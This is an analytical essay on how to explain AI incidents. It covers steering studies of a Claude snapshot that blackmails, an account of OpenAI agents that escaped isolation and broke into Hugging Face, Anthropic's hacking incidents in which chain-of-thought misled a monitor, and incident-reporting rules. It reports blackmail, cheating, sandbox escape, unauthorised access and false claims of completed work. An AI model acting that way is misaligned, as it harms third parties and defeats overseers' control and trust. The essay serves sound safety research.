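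The blackmail test used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released; the released version rarely blackmails anyone. The "desperate" vector became active while the model processed other people's desperate emails, such as Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its own reasoning, and peaked where the model considered that it had seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. When the model went back to routine emails, the activity returned to normal.

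To test whether the vector affected the model's behaviour, the researchers steered the model, which means adding a pattern to its activity, or subtracting it, while it runs. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed someone in 22% of trials across a set of similar scenarios. (The match with Sonnet 4's 22% is a coincidence, since that figure is an average over three kinds of misbehaviour in a different model.) Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse.

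Moderate steering towards "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail too. In a separate test with programming tasks that had no honest solution, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone with only the transcript would have missed this influence.

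The steering results show that the "desperate" vector can affect how often the model resorts to blackmail, but they are less clear about its role when nobody interferes. Steering towards calm might prevent any drastic act, whether or not desperation normally leads to it. A more specific test would let the model run normally but hold the "desperate" vector at the level it has during routine emails. If the 22% blackmail rate fell sharply, the vector's usual rise would be part of what produces blackmail.

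The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these vectors amount to emotions in any functional sense. In people, the same emotion goes with different brain activity on different occasions, whereas each vector is a fixed pattern. Fear also narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they find no such reorganization in Claude. They think the researchers have probably found learned concepts of emotions rather than states that work like emotions.

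Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything, and a concept can influence blackmail just as an emotion can. But the objection affects how to word the explanation. "The model was desperate" goes beyond the evidence, while "the model represented the character it was playing as desperate" fits the evidence well, especially since the same vector was active for Kyle. This wording also fits the reversion hypothesis that the model was continuing a story about a cornered AI.

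### What each history implies about the network

The steering results do not decide between the three histories. Pretraining could have connected desperation with blackmail, since novels do, but a badly chosen reward could have made the same connection later. To choose between histories, researchers need a finding that is more likely on one than on another. For reversion and mistaken reward, the rule is

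odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding | reversion) / P(finding | mistaken reward)

where the odds are how much more probable reversion is than mistaken reward. Suppose researchers find that the base model already connects threats with blackmail. If this finding had an 80% chance of turning up under reversion and a 20% chance under mistaken reward, it makes the odds four times as high. The steering results are about equally likely on both histories, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly move. The 80% and 20% are invented, but the rule explains how answers to different questions can conflict to a greater or lesser degree.

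The table gives findings that would favour or undermine each history. "The link" means whatever leads the network from a threat to blackmail.

| History | Finding that would fit | Finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken reward | The link appears or grows stronger during safety training | The link is just as strong before safety training |
| Bad generalization | The link grows stronger during rewarded work on other tasks, and shares features with cheating on those tasks | Reversing the changes from that work leaves the blackmail rate as it was |
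| Reversion | The base model already has the link, and features for the character Claude are less active than in ordinary chats | The base model lacks the link, or the features for Claude are fully active during blackmail |

Anthropic's study found that the emotion vectors were already present after pretraining, and that later training changed when they became active. This gives reversion limited support, because the base model could have had a concept of desperation without linking it to blackmail. A reward could have created that link later. Researchers could test for the link by giving the base model the emails as the opening of a story and checking whether steering towards "desperate" makes blackmail more common in its continuations. Repeating this on checkpoints from later training would show when the link became stronger.

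The finding that "desperate" increases both cheating and blackmail is also ambiguous, because both bad generalization and reversion would lead us to expect the two behaviors to share a feature. A model rewarded for cheating on impossible tasks might learn to take shortcuts whenever it is under pressure. But the model could also be reverting to patterns from pretraining text, which is full of desperate people who cut corners in all kinds of ways.

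Internal evidence could also help with the dispute over whether models learn blackmail from stories about evil AIs. The model is probably drawing on stories about AI if the features active during blackmail respond mostly to fictional robots in other contexts, and on stories about people if they respond to cornered employees and others with something to lose. The "desperate" vector is weak evidence for stories about people, because Anthropic traces such representations mainly to text by and about people, though a fictional AI facing shutdown may be desperate too.

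Training experiments can also correct the internal account. Kutasov and colleagues designed many of their stories to show an AI staying composed in difficult conversations, and the emotion study recommends including such material in pretraining. Researchers could measure the "desperate" vector in models trained with and without the stories. If the stories reduced both blackmail and the vector's activity, the two accounts would support each other. If the stories reduced blackmail but the vector was equally active in both sets of models, desperation would not explain the difference in blackmail, and the explanation would have to lie later in the network.

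This comparison would also apply both accounts to the same models. At present, the account of training mainly concerns Claude Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, while the account of desperation concerns an early version of Sonnet 4.5. Because the models differ, the two accounts can seem to agree or conflict when they do neither, even if both are correct.

### When a trait changes the selection acting on it

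So far the influence has run one way, from training to the network. Kevin Laland and colleagues, who questioned Mayr's division between proximate and ultimate causes, pointed out that in evolution it often runs both ways. Peacocks have long trains because peahens prefer them, but that preference also evolves as the trains do. Describing the selection on trains therefore requires describing how peahens choose. Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal causation. Where it occurs, what an animal does now helps explain what its descendants will be like, so biologists can't work out the ultimate cause first and leave the mechanism for later.

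Neural networks have the same kind of loop whenever a model's outputs become training data, as they did when OpenAI reused answers that mentioned goblins. A small calculation shows how the two accounts interlock. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers contain some habit, and each round of training makes an answer with the habit *w* times as likely, relative to one without it. After *n* rounds,

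*pₙ* / (1 − *pₙ*) = *wⁿ* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If *w* is 1.5, a habit that starts in 2% of answers appears in about 13% after five rounds, while one that starts in 0.2% reaches only about 1.5%. The reward is the same in both cases, but the models differed to begin with. If the habit never occurs, rewarding it has no effect. An incentive-level account that gives only *w* is therefore incomplete without the habit's starting frequency, which depends on how the model worked before training.

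Anthropic's repairs also contained such loops, because Claude wrote and rewrote the advice used to train Claude. The researchers used Sonnet 4 for the drafts because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. They also tried choosing training examples by the score of a preference model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, but this worked even worse than the plain examples of refusing. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging proper behaviour in such settings, and that this made the selection worse.

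Reciprocal causation means that researchers may not always be able to answer the two questions independently, but the questions are still distinct. A later model's disposition consists in its own weights, even though an earlier model's mechanism helped cause its training. When a failure has been through several rounds of training, researchers have to say which model, at which stage, each claim is about.

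### Interfering while the system develops

Developmental explanations cover histories in which a system's parts and their relations keep changing, so the same event can have different effects early and late. Ylikoski gives the example of a child learning to speak, where the explanation starts with what an infant can perceive and learn, and traces how those capacities turn into the ability to use a language. An ordinary causal explanation takes the system as given and describes what happens when something acts on it.

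Gene knockouts in mice reveal a dependence of this sort, showing that disabling a gene at the start changes the adult, but they don't show the steps in between. Ylikoski warns that although researchers keep the surroundings the same for the altered and normal mice, outside the laboratory a mouse without the gene might seek out different surroundings, which would then affect how it develops. We can treat the environment as fixed when we ask what gives an adult mouse a capacity, but not when we ask how the mouse came to have it.

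The warning applies more to reward-based training than to pretraining. In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the network does, so an altered network and a normal one learn from the same data. In reward-based training, the network learns from its own answers, and disabling a component changes those answers. Researchers would therefore need two versions of the experiment. In one, the altered network would learn from its own answers, which would show the component's full effect on development. In the other, it would learn from a normal network's answers, which would isolate the part of the effect that does not come from training on different answers.

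In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Early in training, some of its attention heads abruptly begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and the model's command of grammar improves soon afterwards. To test whether the links caused the improvement, the researchers added a penalty for them to the training objective. Models trained with the penalty throughout did not develop normal grammatical abilities, but models that had it only briefly, near the start, ended up better than models that never had it.

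The lasting penalty shows that grammar depends on the links, whereas their arriving together left open that the links were a by-product. Delaying the links helped, so their being the best solution cannot be why training favours them. The researchers' explanation is that the links compete with other useful structures while the model is forming. Switching heads off in a finished model could not have revealed this, because by then the competition is over.

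In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) interfered with training to prevent a trait. They worked with two open models and three traits: malice, flattery and making things up. For each trait, they had a model answer questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and under instructions that discouraged it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activity in the two cases. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples that tend to instil the traits. The more this training moved a model's activity along a vector, the more strongly the model showed the corresponding trait afterwards.

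One way to counter the change is to subtract the unwanted trait's vector whenever the finished model runs. This reduced the trait but tended to damage the model's general abilities. Another way is to add the vector during fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards the trait while it learns. Without the push after fine-tuning, the models showed much less of the trait than they otherwise would have, and kept more of their general abilities.

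Simple arithmetic helps explain this. If the training examples call for an amount *d* of a trait, and the added vector already supplies an amount *s*, the weights have to learn only *d* − *s*. When *s* is about as large as *d*, the weights learn almost none of the trait, so almost none remains once the vector is removed. Kutasov and colleagues used a similar idea in one of their repairs. They trained Claude to behave well under an instruction to stop at nothing, reasoning that good behaviour would then require a larger change in the model. Real networks do not add and subtract traits this neatly, but the arithmetic correctly predicts the direction of the effect.

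The experiment connects the two accounts more closely than any study of the blackmail has. It tested both the incentive-level claim that these examples made the model malicious and the circuit-level claim that malice depends on activity along this vector. If supplying the vector during training had made no difference, that would have cast doubt on both. A comparable study of blackmail would repeat the suspected stage of training while adding the "desperate" vector. If bad generalization from rewarded tasks caused the blackmail through desperation, the resulting model should blackmail people less. If the disposition came from pretraining, interfering at that later stage should do little to remove it.

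### When the accounts compete

Whether two accounts can conflict depends largely on how specific they are. "Something in pretraining made blackmail possible" is compatible with almost anything researchers might find in the network, because so little in it could be wrong. "Claude blackmails people because it learned to play the evil AI of science fiction" is easier to contradict, since it implies claims about which features are active, in which model and since when.

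| Relation | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | An answer to one question leaves every answer to the other as likely as before | Steering towards "desperate" increases blackmail, which could happen whether pretraining or a reward made the connection |
| Constraining | An answer to one question makes some answers to the other less likely | If the base model already links threats with blackmail, a later reward is less likely to be the origin |
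| Competing | The accounts imply claims about the same model at the same stage that cannot both be true | Someone infers from its rewards that Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether it knows a fact, while interventions suggest that it checks whether a name is familiar |
| Interlocking | The model's outputs influence its later training, or that of its successors | Claude writes the advice from which Claude learns, so a flaw in one model can pass into the next |

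## Which explanation an incident report owes

After a serious incident, a developer usually has to report before anyone could run the experiments needed to distinguish one training-history explanation from another. Incident-reporting rules deal with this mostly by requiring very little explanation.

### What the rules require

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the July 2026 version, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a serious and irreversible disruption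 of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

A provider can establish a causal link without knowing why the system did what it did. If a hospital's software recommends a fatal dose and a nurse gives it, the logs may be enough to show the link. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but Article 73 does not define "causes" or distinguish between kinds of cause. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. This protects evidence about make-up, because a retrained model may no longer have the structure that produced the failure. The article has no such rule for reward records or checkpoints, which are the evidence about origin. According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's 2025 draft guidance on the article also ties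 the provider's deadlines to a causal link or its reasonable likelihood.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to describing the chain of events and providing a root cause analysis. The analysis has to cover the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The code therefore lists triggers and failed safeguards explicitly, while make-up and origin can be included only as other contributing factors. California's SB 53, also from 2025, doesn't require developers to explain causes. They have to report the date of a critical safety incident, why it qualifies as one, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

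Aviation has a much older standard, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization. It defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions, or combinations of these, that led to an accident. Suppose a disc in a jet engine bursts on take-off. Under this definition, the causes include the strain of take-off, the crack in the disc, the casting flaw from which the crack grew and the inspection that missed it. Investigators should list deeper systemic causes as well as immediate ones, but Annex 13, like the AI rules, does not separate trigger, make-up and origin.

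Annex 13 also makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and naming a cause does not imply fault. The rule is meant to encourage people to speak openly, and it works partly because a public authority investigates rather than the airline. AI developers mostly investigate themselves, and even a company that won't be blamed for what it finds has commercial reasons to prefer some findings to others.

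### Two accounts of one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. The models ran as agents, working towards a goal for hours or days with tools such as a command line. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Some got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

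On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. It disclosed the link the next day in a notice that it updated during the investigation (OpenAI, 2026). On 26 August, the company published a 37-page technical report, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

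In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. The tasks and messages are triggers, whereas persistence is a disposition that OpenAI had deliberately trained into the research model responsible for most of the attack.

The evidence about impossible tasks is fairly strong. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they planned the attack. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved ((93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47). This doesn't establish whether the difference came from difficulty itself or from extra time, because an agent that solves its task can stop, while one with an impossible task keeps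 looking. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

An impossible task was not enough to make an agent join the attack, however. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. If the tasks were spread evenly, at least four thousand agents had an unsolved task, and most of these agents never used the board. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

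Wijk and colleagues also found a trigger that is easy to overlook. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they mistakenly believed a scorer would check how they had obtained each secret string. They had concluded this after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Early on, the agents had worked out how to calculate the strings without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these for full marks.

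The claims about make-up rest mainly on the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or attempts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI emphasizes the solutions instead, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding them online. This difference affects the repair, since hiding the solutions better would not deter an agent looking for the scorer.

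OpenAI also ran a new test after the incident. When the test used the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's released products, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold, so the tendency evidently depends a great deal on circumstances. But the test does not show what the tendency consists of, and OpenAI cites no features inside the model. Wijk and colleagues worked from messages and transcripts and could not run the main model. Strictly speaking, both investigations describe a disposition without giving a constitutive explanation of it.

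To find the origin of the behavior, OpenAI searched the reasoning that models had produced in past training runs. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a reward. During part of one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. Unauthorized messages between agents were about as common at the end of a run as at the start, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks agents generalized this habit from training in which they cooperated through an approved tool.

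These trends fit the claim that rewards taught the model to break out, but a model that was simply getting better at finding weaknesses would produce them too. OpenAI could test the two explanations by continuing training from an early checkpoint with and without the exploitable tasks, but it reports no such comparison.

Dated alerts and logs support most of the claims about failed safeguards. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service that supplied them with software. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood what the message board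 meant. The company had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than research runs. OpenAI says that its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is a prediction that the logs do not record.

Outsiders checked only part of this account. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether the safeguards were effective. OpenAI had one question added about the trigger, namely whether the benchmark had contributed. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained, citing intellectual property. The public therefore has independent evidence about the trigger and the agents' stated reasons, but depends on OpenAI alone for information about the behaviour's origin and most of the failed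 safeguards.

### The case for explaining the event first

An incident report describes a specific event that affected specific people, who need to know about it soon. Hugging Face had to find out which passwords and keys the agents had taken before it could be sure it had replaced them all. The evidence is also best early on, while logs are complete and staff remember what they decided.

Another reason to prioritize failed safeguards is that repairing them helps regardless of why the model misbehaved. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organizations during hacking exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Isolation contains a model whether it is reckless or merely confused, so the developer can put it in place before knowing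 which it is.

It is harder to decide which missing safeguards count as causes. Many precautions would have prevented the break-in, including never testing models on cyberattacks, and a report can't list them all. A reasonable standard is to include those that the developer had planned, that a rule required, or that were common practice. By this standard, there were three faults at OpenAI. The isolation was in place but failed. The June alert worked, but staff decided not to stop the run. Monitoring of the agents' reasoning did not yet cover this kind of test. Fixing the first requires better engineering, the second a different rule about when to stop a run, and the third adding monitoring for such tests.

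Any event looks unlikely when described in enough detail, so a report that concentrates on the event can make the failure seem rarer than it is. OpenAI calls the break-in an "outlier scenario", but its own chronology suggests that the conditions behind it were common. Agents in training left notes for each other in May, and by 26 May they had gained internet access that they were not supposed to have. In June, other agents took over the software service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Over a fifth of the benchmark's tasks had never been solved, and OpenAI had trained the main model not to give up. If a small trigger is enough to cause a failure, identifying that trigger does little to help people who have to work with similar models.

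### The case for explaining the origin

OpenAI shut down the research model in July, but that did not change the training tasks that rewarded agents for breaking out. Any model trained on them later could learn the same habit, which is the practical reason to report the origin. This also matters to other companies, because they too train agents on large numbers of automatically graded tasks. OpenAI found that models start probing their surroundings when their tools don't work, and every developer can look for that specific behavior.

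An account of a failure's origin can also identify the decisions behind it. "The model was highly persistent" describes only the model, whereas "OpenAI trained the model to be persistent and gave it some tasks that could not be solved as intended" describes what people did. OpenAI explains that its training runs are so large that it is hard to ensure every task is solvable. That may well be true, but readers can judge the trade-off only if they know that someone made it. Describing such choices is compatible with Annex 13, which rules out apportioning blame but not stating what people did. A regulator or a court can decide separately whether anyone was at fault.

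However, the origin is the hardest part to establish. OpenAI's own report gives a reason to be cautious about its account. On 19 July, agents from another internal model, with different later training, used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access to the software service. Their job was easier than the first agents', but the episode still suggests that the later training of one research model may not be the whole explanation. The two models might share something from earlier training, or perhaps many capable agents would behave this way in such a setting.

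Sometimes the search for an origin fails. Anthropic searched its production models and training data, back to the Claude 4 series, for the source of a fault it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with its task. It found examples in reward-based training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging them. Anthropic reported that it had found no definitive root cause. A rule requiring developers to name the origin would penalize this kind of honesty and encourage them to name whichever reward seemed to fit. It would be better to require them to look for the origin and publish the results, even if they don't find it.

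### The case for explaining the make-up

Knowing what happened and how a model was trained may not be enough to tell whether the model or its successors would do it again. Anthropic built a simulated version of its most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In a related test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did such things about 30% of the time. Anyone deciding whether to use the newer models needs the 30% figure more than an account of the original incident, though Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict the models' real behavior.

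Anthropic's investigation is also the best argument for looking beyond what a model writes about its reasons. Its first account, in July, described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. A faulty setup had connected the models to the real internet, and they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. Anthropic based this explanation on the models' chain of thought, where they repeatedly said so. In September, it withdrew the explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

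The revision rests largely on resampling, which means rerunning a model from some point in the transcript after editing the evidence it sees. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If its belief in a simulation had explained the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so its assumption did affect what it did.

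These experiments concern dispositions, and developers can often do them within weeks. Working out what a disposition consists of is a bigger task. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, which weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed. Internal evidence would be most valuable in cases like this, where a model's words may not match what drives its actions. The same mismatch can make a safeguard fail. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning also convinced the monitor that nothing was real.

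A report should therefore give a tested description of the model's disposition more often than an account of the circuits behind it. Even testing the description requires access to the model. After its research model broke into another company, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This precaution is sensible, but it also prevents the experiments that would show how readily the model does such things. Since OpenAI kept restricted copies, it could allow some of these experiments later in a properly isolated setting.

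### What different readers need

In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Carlos Zednik argues that a good explanation of a machine-learning system depends on what the person asking has to do. He uses Marr's levels of analysis to sort people's questions into what the system does and why, how it does it, and where in the system this happens. Someone refused a loan needs to know why, in terms of facts such as income. A developer repairing the system needs to know how and where.

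Readers of the reports on the Hugging Face break-in also have different decisions to make.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Which access to close and whom to warn | The sequence of events |
| A company that uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that took part | Whether to let it work unsupervised | Its disposition under the company's own conditions |
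| Another AI developer | Which training tasks to check | The origin |
| A regulator | Whether tests of this kind may continue | The failed safeguards, and whether the disposition remains |
| A researcher who designs monitors | Which signals to watch | The make-up, including internal features |

Marr's levels leave out history, so Zednik's scheme needs an addition for the developer who wants to know which training tasks taught the agents to break out.

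Another weakness of tailoring an explanation to its readers is that a developer who chooses the readers can also choose what to leave out. A report for security engineers can cover weaknesses in the software thoroughly and omit training, on the grounds that security engineers don't need it. But published reports also reach people the writers didn't have in mind, and those people may be the only ones with a reason to question the training. Zednik's argument is a good guide to what each version of a report should put first, but it does little to justify leaving a kind of explanation out of every version.

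### Deadlines, secrecy and mistaken causes

The kinds of explanation differ in how soon a developer can support them and in how they tend to go wrong.

| Explanation | When evidence is likely | What a developer may want to keep secret | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Days, from logs and reruns | Prompts and details about third parties | Treating it as the whole explanation |
| Failed safeguards | Days to weeks | Weaknesses that others could still exploit | Stopping at the last person who could have intervened |
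| Disposition | Weeks, if someone can safely run the model | What unreleased models can do | Taking the model's stated reasons at face value |
| Internal make-up | Months, and often not at all | Weights and research tools | Treating the first circuit that works as the only one |
| Origin | Weeks for a hypothesis, much longer for a test | Training data and rewards | Choosing a reward because it fits |

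A 15-day deadline leaves little time for anything beyond the first two rows, so the rules are right to allow an incomplete first report. But people may keep believing the first explanation even if it is wrong. Anthropic published early to disclose the incidents quickly, and it did not correct what it had said about Claude's beliefs until September. It could have disclosed them just as quickly by stating that the models had repeatedly called their surroundings simulated and that Anthropic did not yet know whether this explained their actions.

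The later rows need a different kind of deadline, tied to what the developer wants to do next. The developer should test whether the disposition is still there before it runs the model again in similar conditions or releases a closely related model. It should publish its hypothesis about the disposition's origin, along with any evidence against it, before it reuses the suspected training tasks. An account of internal features is worth requiring when the developer relies on one, for example by claiming that a repair removed the disposition rather than hiding it.

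Secrecy is a better reason for limiting who sees the evidence than for leaving it out. Details of an open weakness could help attackers, and a developer's training methods are worth money to its competitors. An independent investigator can examine such material and publish a conclusion without it, but the terms of access can limit what the investigator publishes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say they found no important redactions beyond those they noted. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, a worry an aviation authority doesn't have because it can investigate without an invitation. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

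Independent investigators also have limits. The three had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These copies made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One copy did not make clear that an agent's act was malicious or deceptive, though it was plainly both. More time would probably improve the accuracy of such a report as much as more data would.

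### A specimen finding

In this invented example, a housing association uses an AI assistant to answer tenants' emails. On 3 March, the assistant told 41 tenants that an engineer had checked their gas boilers when no one had.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger.** The assistant could not reach the booking records from 9:10 to 11:40. | It sent all 41 replies in that period. When investigators reran the emails, it gave 33 false confirmations without the records and none with them. | Why it answered eight emails properly in the rerun. Chance may be the reason. |
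| **Failed safeguard.** Nobody saw the alert about the lost connection. | The system sent the alert at 9:12 to a mailbox that no one had opened since January. | Whether staff would have stopped the assistant in time. |
| **Disposition.** When the assistant can't look something up, it often claims that it has. | It did so for 305 of 500 new test emails, and for 20 of 500 after its instructions told it to report failed look-ups. | Whether two other products that use the same model do this. |
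| **Make-up.** A feature that registers failed look-ups may have too little influence on the reply. | Strengthening the feature prevented the false claim in 6 of 20 cases. | What else contributes, and whether the feature works this way without interference. |
| **Origin.** Training may have rewarded claims of success. | In 100 pairs of training answers after a failed look-up, the automatic grader preferred the one that claimed success 71 times. | Whether a model trained with a different grader would behave better. Nobody has tried. |

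If the housing association's report said only "Root cause: database outage", it would leave out why the assistant invented the boiler checks instead of reporting that it couldn't access the records. The outage explains why tenants received false confirmations on that morning rather than the one before. Making the database more reliable would leave the assistant's tendency to invent checks in place for the next interruption.

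The assistant gave a false answer to 80% of the original emails when investigators reran them, but to only 61% of the new test emails. The finding reports these rates separately because the original 41 emails were in the sample for having already produced a false answer, so they overstate how often it happens. The reruns are useful for identifying what triggers a false answer, but not for measuring the assistant's disposition to give one.

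The changed instructions reduced the rate from 61% to 4%, which is reason enough to adopt them. That reduction doesn't support the claim about training, because the instructions would probably have lowered the rate no matter what the grader had rewarded. Evidence of the grader's preference has the same limit as the reward audit in OpenAI's goblin investigation, and only another training run could overcome it.

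Each row can also be corrected separately. If the model still invents boiler checks after the developer retrains it with a new grader, the developer has to withdraw the claim about origin but can keep the tenants' dates, the unread mailbox and the 61%. Anthropic's phrase "operational failures" instead combined a fact about a faulty internet setting with a guess about what Claude believed, so when the guess turned out to be doubtful, Anthropic had to revise its whole description of the incidents.
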